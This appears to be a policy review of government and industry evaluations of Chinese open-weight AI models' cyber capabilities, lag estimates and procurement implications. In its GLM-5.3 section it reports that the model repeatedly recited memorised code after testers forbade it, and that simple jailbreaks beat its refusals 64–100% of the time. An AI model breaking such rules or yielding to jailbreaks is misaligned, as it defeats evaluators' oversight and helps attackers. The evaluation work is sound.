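The appendices give the scores, benchmark descriptions, test settings and statistical method, so a specialist can check them. But the score table doesn't explain its ± sign, which is an important omission. It gives GLM-5.2's result on a set of hacking challenges as 39.3 ± 2.9. For 285 tasks, 2.9 points is one standard error, so the 95% interval is about twice as wide, from 34% to 45%. In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI used the same sign for 95% intervals on its overall scores.

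The report contains no risk model, threshold or recommendation. Leicht, who wants to separate testing from advocacy, might approve of leaving recommendations to others. But an official who reads that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 in cyber capability still has to find out what attackers could do with Opus 4.6.

### Three benchmarks: ExploitBench, CTF-Archive and PortBench

ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 flags per flaw, for steps ranging from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code on the target. CAISI reports the share of available flags that a model captured, so GLM-5.2's score of 21.4% doesn't mean that it wrote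 complete exploits for 21.4% of the flaws.

CTF-Archive is a public set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, which CAISI drew from a training platform at Arizona State University. PortBench, which CAISI built and has kept private, tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. Hidden tests check whether the new version behaves like the original.

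| Benchmark (scores in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | no score | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39.3 | 32 (partly estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
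| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 is level with Opus 4.8 on science questions and slightly ahead in mathematics, but its ExploitBench score is little more than half that of Opus 4.8. A plain average would hide the gap on ExploitBench and would vary with the number of easy test sets CAISI included.

### Item response theory

CAISI combines the benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The AI models are the students and the tasks are the exam questions. CAISI uses the simplest version, in which the chance that model i solves task j is

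p = 1/(1 + exp(−(θi − δj))),

where θi is the model's ability and δj is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match the whole record of successes and failures.

METR's time-horizon curve has the same shape, but METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. Item response theory needs no human timings, because it infers a task's difficulty from which models fail it. But the resulting scores have no meaning outside the comparison, since adding 100 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged.

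The method can compare models that took different tests, as long as results from other models link those tests. Suppose model A solves half of an easy set and model B solves half of a hard set, so their averages are equal. A third model, C, solves 75% of the easy set and 25% of the hard one. C is therefore better than A and worse than B, which puts B well ahead of A.

CAISI reports a model's ability in points, on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A lead of D points multiplies them by 10^(D/400), so a 120-point lead multiplies them by 10^0.3, or about 2. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of success on a task, its odds are 1 to 1, and the stronger model's odds are about 2 to 1, a chance of about 67%.

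The same lead matters less on very easy and very hard tasks. The last column of the table below uses May's 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 (1,260) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (800).

| Weaker model's chance | With 120 more points | With 460 more points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 67% | 93% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

A single ability score is based on the assumption that models differ along one line, from weak to strong. GLM-5.2 doesn't quite fit this assumption, because its cyber skills match those of a newer American model than its overall skills do. CAISI measures cyber skills on a separate scale, which officials concerned with cyberattacks should use.

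### How CAISI gets "eight months behind"

CAISI plots each model's ability against its release date. A Chinese model's lag is the number of months between its release and the earlier date when American models reached the same ability. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. The trend lines for the two countries are also roughly eight months apart.

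Sampling error adds little uncertainty to this figure. V4 Pro scored 800, with a 95% interval of ±28 points. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American models gained around 200 points in the six months up to Opus 4.6, which scored 999. At that rate of about 33 points a month, the interval amounts to less than a month in each direction.

The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro performed about as well as American models that were two months old. Changing the tests changed the estimated lag by six months.

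CAISI also changed its own selection of benchmarks between May and July. The July calculation left out ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points, and this probably made Chinese models look closer to the frontier. GLM-5.2 came out about six months after GPT-5.2, a gap two months shorter than the one calculated in May, but the difference doesn't establish that China is catching up.

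A lag in months also doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are (CNAS, 2026). If American models passed a dangerous level of capability a year ago, a Chinese model eight months behind has passed it too.

### Scores for tests that a model did not finish

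V4 Pro's 32% score on CTF-Archive is partly an estimate. CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used item response theory to fill in the missing results from the ones it had.

An evaluator who knows a model's ability and the difficulty of the untested tasks can calculate the model's chance of success on each one. If three tasks remain, with difficulties 120 points below the model's ability, equal to it and 240 points above it, the chances of success are 67%, 50% and 20%. The expected score on the three tasks is therefore about 46%.

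Imputing a score works well if the model resembles the others in the data. If V4 Pro is unusually bad at the kind of challenge it didn't attempt, the estimate will be too high. CAISI marks the number as imputed in both reports but gives no margin of error. V4 Pro is the only other open-weight model in the GLM-5.2 score table, and it has no ExploitBench score, so the table alone is weak support for the finding that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber skills of any open-weight model.

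### The controls

CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own cloud servers, so it knew exactly which version it was testing and didn't have to send private test questions to a Chinese company. But its results may not describe the services that Z.ai and DeepSeek run themselves, where the companies can add filters or change the model.

A badly configured server could make a model look weaker than it is. To check for this, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026. It also used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. For mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai recommends; scores were 5–10% lower without it. These choices make it harder to argue that CAISI handicapped the Chinese model.

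CAISI used different safeguard settings for its capability tests and its safeguard tests. Some safeguards are trained into the model, while others, such as filters that scan requests, run separately on the company's servers. For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the separate filters switched off, to measure the most the models could do. For the safeguard tests, it used the American models as the public gets them. It tested the Chinese models without added filters, as anyone who downloads them would get them.

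The two sets of results have to be read together because a criminal may get more help from GLM-5.2 than from Opus 4.8, even though Opus 4.8 is better at writing exploits. The public version of Opus 4.8 has filters against exploit writing, while GLM-5.2 refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks.

GLM-5.2 did refuse most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Its refusals therefore seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what the work involves. They offer little protection anyway, because anyone with the weights can remove them. CAISI tested no modified versions and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

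GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, but CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct. An official can therefore conclude that the model's refusals are weaker, but can't conclude that it would help anyone make a weapon.

### Objections to the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro close to the best American models, while the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it eight months behind. Readers may suspect that CAISI picked tests that favour American companies, particularly since outsiders can't inspect its private tests.

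CAISI gives two reasons to trust its selection of benchmarks. First, it committed to the set before it saw any results. Second, two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used, were not public, so their tasks are much less likely to be in a model's training data.

In the published scores, V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the seven public benchmarks and trailed by 1 point on GPQA-Diamond, 5 on SWE-bench Verified and 14 on CTF-Archive. It trailed by 16 and 17 points on the two private benchmarks. Without the private benchmarks and CTF-Archive, V4 Pro would have looked about as good as Opus 4.6, which is what DeepSeek's own results indicated.

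CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag may still be right. Most of the public sets on which V4 Pro did well are close to saturated, with nearly every model scoring above 90%, and V4 Pro also trailed on CTF-Archive, which is public. But the estimate averages nearly equal performance on science and mathematics with a much longer lag on hard hacking, programming and puzzle tasks. An agency that wants a model to answer science questions should look at the science scores instead.

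CAISI could answer the rest of the objection by publishing its list of benchmarks before each evaluation and letting an institute in another country run PortBench. Outsiders currently have to take CAISI's word that it fixed the list in advance.

CAISI also scores models lower on SWE-bench Verified than other evaluators do, and says differences in prompts, scaffolds and token budgets are the likely cause. It gave every model the same agent and budget, which makes the comparison fairer, but a tight budget could still lower scores more for models that need many tokens to reason.

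CAISI's cost comparison included only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, because CAISI excluded those that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much a customer would save by choosing V4 Pro over an expensive American model. But the rule gave V4 Pro the toughest American competitor on price, and V4 Pro was still cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, the results ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

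Whether V4 Pro is cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini depends on the job. Per million tokens, V4 Pro costs $1.74 for new input, $0.0145 for input already stored on the server, and $3.48 for output. GPT-5.4 mini costs $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50, respectively. An agent that rereads its own record might use 100,000 tokens of new input, 2 million of stored input and 50,000 of output, which would cost $0.38 with V4 Pro and $0.45 with GPT-5.4 mini. Reading a million tokens of new documents and writing 50,000 tokens of output would cost $1.91 with V4 Pro and $0.98 with GPT-5.4 mini.

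CAISI counted costs only for tasks that both models solved, though customers pay for failures too. It also used the developers' list prices, which don't apply to companies that run the model on their own servers. Even so, the result reversed the September 2025 finding that the American model was cheaper. A purchasing rule based on the first report would have been out of date in eight months.

### Federal purchasing

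MeriTalk reported that CAISI, under its agreement with the General Services Administration, helps federal buyers select and interpret benchmarks and does hands-on testing. None of the four reports on Chinese models would give a buyer enough information to decide on a purchase, because they contain almost nothing about ordinary office work. The hijacking tests come closest, because in them an agent handles emails, calendar entries and documents, as it might in a government office.

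The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their systems, in a directive dated 24 July 2026 and published in October. This is the government's strictest purchasing decision on Chinese AI, and it seems to rest on grounds other than these reports. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order followed a recommendation from the Federal Acquisition Security Council and "affiliated evidence", and it allows agencies to request exceptions. EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) attributes the order to a risk to sensitive information.

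CAISI's recent tests can't confirm or rule out that risk, because CAISI ran the models on its own servers and learned nothing about what DeepSeek does with the data customers send it. The order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, some of which may never send data to China. For those products, evidence on hijacking would be more relevant.

The order applies only to DeepSeek and its affiliates, not to Z.ai or Moonshot. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, has proposed a No Adversarial AI Act that would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems, according to the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The ban would depend on where a model comes from, regardless of its test results.

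### Congress and the House chairs' report

Measuring China's lag in months is popular in Congress. In written testimony for an April 2026 hearing, Mahmood put China "about seven months behind", shortly before CAISI published its figure of eight months. Lawmakers have since focused more on American companies' use of Chinese models. In September, a bill advanced that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*, 2026).

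The most detailed treatment is a 20 November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two House committees (House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China, 2026). They cite NIST's finding that Z.ai's newest model, evidently GLM-5.3, was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. They also cite an American developer's report that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. They conclude that nobody can still assume Chinese models are "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity.

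Their example casts more doubt on the word "safely" than on the number, since a model that matches one from five months earlier is still almost six months behind. But the developer of the American model it matched had held that model back. CAISI's July report had already put GLM-5.2 only about four months behind in cyber. The chairs also cite public reports that the attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If those reports are correct, a model well behind the frontier was good enough for those attacks.

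NIST's finding supports only part of the chairs' argument. It ranks the model as the "most cyber-capable open-weight model" but doesn't establish how much damage anyone could do with it. It also doesn't address the chairs' main commercial worry, that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers. The chairs rely on evidence from the companies to support that concern. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

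*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports 12 recommendations. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want the government to evaluate these models systematically, and warn that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave.

Evaluating Chinese open-weight models systematically would take much more work than CAISI has done so far. Its four reports assessed six models from three companies, while IANS reports that DoorDash alone had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and customising a model can change its behaviour, so even a thorough test of the original wouldn't establish how Airbnb's versions behave.

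## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: quick assessments and several evaluators

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights (trained parameters) by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together and published their findings on 23 July, a week after the release and before the weights were due. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 had taken a month.

Those four days mattered because Moonshot could still watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from the same month, a developer loses these options permanently when it publishes the weights. The British and American governments could also ask Moonshot to wait, and they could warn the operators of vulnerable systems before everybody had the model.

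### An attack on a simulated company

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two main tests. On ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser flaws that CAISI had also used for GLM-5.2, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

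The other test used a cyber range, a simulated computer network where a model attempts a multi-step attack. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens. Over ten attempts, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models.

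K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most successful models had done so six and seven times. With so few attempts, the 95% interval for K3's true completion rate runs from about 2% to 40%. GPT-5.5 had completed the range twice in ten attempts in an earlier UK AISI test, according to Digital Today, so completions alone can't distinguish K3 from GPT-5.5. The average number of steps completed is more informative because it also uses the failed attempts. In its nine failed attempts, K3 got about 15 steps in on average.

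A one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt would give about a 65% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. But the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while in a real company the first failed attempt might alert someone. The simulation's designers also made sure that a way through existed.

UK AISI and CAISI kept their conclusion within these limits. They judged K3 capable of attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The office network of a small water company might well fit that description, but the conclusion doesn't cover the industrial control systems that run its pumps. UK AISI has a separate range for such systems, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed when the institute tested GPT-5.5.

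### What "preliminary" left out

Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes could run only some of their cyber tests on it. They estimated K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, but for the other models they used more tasks from more areas of hacking. K3's position on the chart of American and Chinese progress is therefore less certain than the other models' positions.

The institutes also didn't have K3's weights, so they could not retrain it and measure what it would do with its refusals removed. This probably made little difference to these tests, since K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The assessment doesn't cover biology, agent hijacking or the handling of customers' data. An official could cite it to say that K3 is weaker than the leading models at two kinds of hacking task, but not that K3 is "safe".

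Quick tests are more reliable when a model succeeds than when it fails. Once a model has completed the attack and someone has checked the transcript and found no cheating, further testing won't undo the result, but a low average might rise with better prompts or a larger budget. On 23 July, the finding that K3 could complete the range was therefore firmer than the finding that it was well behind the frontier.

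The institutes updated the page on 12 August without listing the changes. Anyone who later reviews a decision from July can't tell from the page which figures the officials had at the time. A dated list of corrections would solve this with almost no effort.

### How much time the gap gives defenders

UK AISI's study of the open-weight gap used a broader set of tests on two older models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, at four levels from "technical non-expert" to "expert", and also tested it on the cyber ranges. It then looked for earlier closed models with similar results.

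GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on the short tasks. On the ranges it matched only Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. CAISI had also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills comparable to those of Opus 4.6. The two institutes work together, but they used largely different tasks here, so their agreement adds some support to the finding.

UK AISI treats the longer gap on the ranges as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job. The short tasks are also limited, since only eight of the 70 are at expert level.

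The institute concludes that the gap has narrowed to 4 to 7 months, from the 6 to 10 months it measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The narrowing is plausible but not certain, because the two ranges overlap and the newer one comes from only two models. It was also unclear whether open-weight developers could repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

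The gap gives defenders time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before attackers get similar models without the filters. Those models also cost attackers less to run. At the developers' list prices, a full-length range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, although V4 Pro did not get as far.

### Four assessments of GLM-5.3

The next jump came within weeks, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model capable enough to justify holding back the weights for two weeks of safety work, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime. According to Baptista and Chen, who covered the launch, Z.ai added systems to screen requests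 and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out. Anthropic followed on 29 September with *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares GLM-5.3 with Claude. The security firm Irregular reported in October, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises its tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government IT agency, published on 30 October, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. CAISI's estimate of the model's lag comes from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

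| | CAISI | Anthropic | Irregular | Japan's institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How does the model compare with US and other open-weight models? | Has advanced exploit-writing spread to a model with weak safeguards? | Can it carry out multi-stage attacks, and does it follow rules? | Has the gap seen with GLM-5.2 closed? |
| Access | Public weights | Public weights, plus Anthropic's own restricted models | Official release of the weights | Public model |
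| Tests | Included ExploitBench, best of three tries | 410 attempts to build exploits; attacks on safeguards | 13 attack scenarios; bug-finding; rule-following | ExploitBench, normally one try |
| Main result | Most cyber-capable open-weight model; about four months behind | Success in 12% of attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview | Completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once | 8.34 points out of 16, against 3.37 for GLM-5.2 |
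| Safeguards and cheating | Headline finding concerns capability | Simple techniques beat the safeguards 64–100% of the time | No refusals; recited memorised code when told not to | Warns that training data may have included the answers |
| Interest | Government body with a duty to promote US AI | Competitor of Z.ai | Sells security expertise | Government body that advises on security |

### How a faulty setting hid the model's ability

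The Japanese institute nearly reported the opposite result. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, compared with 2.80 for its predecessor. ExploitBench awards points only when a model submits its code to a scoring tool, and the transcripts showed that GLM-5.3 never called the tool on 32 of the 41 tasks.

The harness was also losing most of the model's reasoning, which appeared in only 6.4% of the recorded exchanges. The institute changed three settings at once. It sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it at each turn, kept new reasoning in the record, and explicitly switched on the reasoning mode. GLM-5.3 then used the scoring tool on every task, and its average rose to 8.34. It reached the highest level of control on eight flaws, compared with none for GLM-5.2.

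Because the institute changed the settings together, it can't say which one mattered. Restoring them one at a time would take three more full runs and cost about $2,000, at the institute's estimate of $679 per run. The answer would be useful to anyone else who tests the model.

The institute's comparison with Opus 4.8 is uneven because it remeasured both GLM models under the new settings but kept the old score of 5.22 for Opus 4.8. That score is 33% of the available points, while CAISI had measured 38% in July. GLM-5.3's score is well above both figures, so it probably does rank higher, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

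| Who ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 | Tries per flaw | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| Japan's institute, original settings | One | 4% |
| Japan's institute, corrected settings | One | 52% |
| Z.ai | Three, results pooled | 54% |
| CAISI | Three, best one counted | About 61% |

Apart from the faulty run, the scores are within about nine points of one another. Extra tries may explain why CAISI's score is higher than Japan's, but not why it is higher than Z.ai's, because pooling everything a model achieved in three tries can't give less credit than counting the best of the same three. The gap with Z.ai must come from chance or another setting. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the company ran the model in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, with no web search and a limit of 300 rounds, the same limit as Japan's.

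### Where the evaluators agree and differ

Every evaluator that compared GLM-5.3 with other open-weight models found it the strongest or far ahead of its predecessor. However, three of the scores come from ExploitBench, so a weakness in that benchmark would affect all three. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber exercises, and if these resembled ExploitBench's tasks, the scores would overstate the model's general skill. Irregular's scenarios provide stronger confirmation because Irregular designed them separately, drawing on real incidents.

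Estimates of how far behind GLM-5.3 is look less consistent. CAISI estimates about four months. Anthropic put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, about four months before GLM-5.3. The two findings are nearly the same, though "four months behind" sounds more reassuring than "as good as a model too dangerous to release". Epoch AI's cyber index gives a longer gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models, so the choice of tests affects the estimated lag more than the ranking.

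Irregular's result of three scenarios out of 13 seems much weaker than near-parity with Mythos Preview. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten, though in a separate assessment with somewhat different tests. Astra is newer than Mythos Preview, which explains part of the contrast. Irregular's tasks also require a long chain of steps, while Anthropic's figure is for building single exploits. UK AISI had found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which was further behind on long attacks than on short tasks.

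Success rates from different reports can't be compared directly. UK AISI and CAISI report that leading models exploited about half of ExploitBench's flaws to run their own code, but Anthropic reports only 14% for Mythos Preview. The evaluations probably used different tasks or different definitions of success.

Anthropic had to use simple techniques to get past the model's refusals, whereas Irregular met no refusals. The wording of the requests may explain the difference, as it seemed to explain GLM-5.2's uneven refusals in CAISI's tests.

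Irregular was the only one of the four to make rule-breaking a central question. In one test, its researchers planted bugs in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that remembers the original code can spot the changes, and remembered code played a part in about 80% of the successful runs they examined. No rule in that test forbade this, but when the researchers did forbid the model to recite code from memory, it repeatedly did so anyway and still reached the right answers. Testers can stop an agent from looking up solutions by cutting off its internet access, but that doesn't stop it from using solutions it remembers.

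This weakens claims that GLM-5.3 can discover unknown flaws more than it weakens claims that the model can exploit known ones. ExploitBench tests only whether a model can exploit known flaws, and its scoring tool runs the submitted code to see whether it works. The Japanese institute warns that GLM-5.3 may still have seen published exploits in training. It also notes that the tests ran one browser component by itself, without the protections of a full browser.

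### Anthropic's interest in the result

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had kept Mythos Preview from general release. It would gain if governments restricted free rivals, or if customers came to see strong safeguards as a reason to pay. OpenAI has a similar interest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned against open-weight models with near-frontier hacking skills.

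Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine what it chose to measure and how it described the result, but it doesn't make the measurement wrong. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Anthropic counted 50 successful exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 6 in Mythos Preview's, so the claim that the two are close is fair.

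Z.ai's own scores also support the claim, but they add only limited evidence because Z.ai wants customers to think its model is powerful, and Anthropic wants governments to think the same. CAISI and the Japanese institute are better checks because neither sells a competing model, although CAISI has a national interest in how Chinese models compare.

The comparison of safeguards depends more on Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues report that the techniques that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The other three assessments don't test this, and Anthropic knows its own filters better than other developers'. An official who wants to cite the contrast should ask UK AISI or another outside evaluator to repeat the comparison.

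The strongest objection to the warning came from the AI writer Nathan Lambert. According to Blanco, Lambert pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights came out, and argued that this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but investigators often can't tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine, and attacks can take months to come to light. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities can also help defenders. Z.ai goes further, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have tools as good as those Anthropic reserves for selected partners.

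### What an official could do on each date

On 23 July, the K3 assessment gave officials time to ask Moonshot for a delay but no strong argument for one, because K3 was well behind models already on sale. It did justify telling small organisations to fix basic weaknesses before the weights were released. The same findings in late August would have supported the same advice, but attackers would by then have had the model for a month.

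The timing was worse for GLM-5.3, the more capable model. None of the four evaluators had published anything during the two weeks when Z.ai was holding back the weights, so officials without their own access had to rely on the developer's claims. Those two weeks were the last chance to influence the release, and a short assessment like the one for K3 would have been more useful then than any of the longer ones that followed.

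By 17 September the weights were public, so CAISI's finding could inform only defence and purchasing. A cyber agency could, for example, have shortened its deadlines for installing browser updates. Anthropic's report, twelve days later, gave the agency reason to plan as if refusals would not stop attackers. Neither report was enough to justify a ban on open-weight models, because a ban would also require evidence of their harms and benefits.

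Irregular's report was the most useful to an office considering deploying GLM-5.3 as an agent. Irregular advises organisations to test whether the model follows restrictions before giving it more access, and to monitor its reasoning and actions as well as its answers. A buyer could require both practices in a contract.

The Japanese case shows how a thorough report can come too late. On 2 October the institute published a note on GLM-5.2, concluding that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent at the time of testing. By then GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month, and CAISI's assessment of it was two weeks old. A Japanese official who read only the note would have had an accurate account of GLM-5.2, but attackers already had reason to switch to GLM-5.3.

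The 30 October report corrected that and offered the most practical advice of the four. Security teams have more flaws than they have time to patch, and existing lists rank them by severity or by known attacks. The institute proposes adding evidence of which flaws AI models can exploit. 日本時事新聞 describes the steps: check which weakness the model actually used, check whether the organisation runs the affected version and exposes it to the internet, then decide how soon to patch. The institute has not tested whether this improves the order of patching, and it warns against postponing a patch only because a model failed to exploit the flaw.

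A July column in Lawfare argues that governments should prioritize such defensive work because keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". That is true of models whose weights are already public. But for a model still on its developer's servers, a two-week delay gives defenders two more weeks to patch, provided an evaluator tells them in time what to prepare for.

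## Two overviews for governments: the UK Trends Report and the International AI Safety Report

By November 2026, an official who wanted to understand GLM-5.3 had four assessments to read. Few officials can read that much about every model, so governments also support overviews that combine many results. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* mainly presents results from the institute's own tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) brings together published research.

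| | Trends Report | International Report |
|---|---|---|
| Latest edition | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| Evidence | UK AISI's tests of more than 30 models, with some surveys and outside data | Research published before December 2025 |
| Writers | UK AISI | More than 30 independent writers |
| Subjects | Cyber, biology and chemistry, autonomy, safeguards, some social effects | These and others, including crime, jobs and risk management |
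| Policy recommendations | None | None |

### How internal results became public trends

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing frontier models in November 2023. For two years it shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It decided to publish because it thought the public needed the data too, given how fast AI was progressing.

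Each model normally attempted each task ten times. The institute calculated a success rate for each task, averaged the rates, and plotted the average against the model's release date. A stepped line on the charts marks the best result so far, so it describes the best models rather than typical ones. A weaker new model doesn't change the line, and a lucky high score stays there until another model beats it.

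The error bars show one standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task success rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If the standard deviation is 40 percentage points, 100 tasks give a standard error of 40/√100 = 4 points and a 95% interval of about ±8 points. Running each task 100 times instead of 10 would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks.

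### The main numbers

| Measure | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of cyber task completed half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | About 50% |
| Success on hour-long software tasks | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Biology questions, compared with experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |
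| Success on 11 simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |

For the first row, UK AISI used METR's method, with experts estimating how long each task would take a person, and found that task length doubled about every eight months. In May 2026, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that staff had already put the doubling time at 4.7 months in February. Task length grows almost threefold a year at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. By May, two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had exceeded even the faster trend.

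The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving one out gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The tasks are a bigger problem, because the institute had timed people on only a little over a third of them, and just six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, which the institute describes as relatively low. Without that limit, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a time horizon.

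The biology result comes from a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts scored 38% on it, so a model that does 60% better scores about 61%. Experts scored 48% on the matching chemistry set. The experts had doctorates or equivalent experience, which could mean four years in biosecurity policy, so "PhD-level" describes them only loosely.

UK AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet. How many more people succeed with AI depends on the success rate without it, which UK AISI does not give. The same odds ratio would raise a success rate of 20% to 54%, or one of 60% to 88%. Participants did no laboratory work, unlike those in the Active Site trial, where AI made no significant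 difference to the core tasks.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

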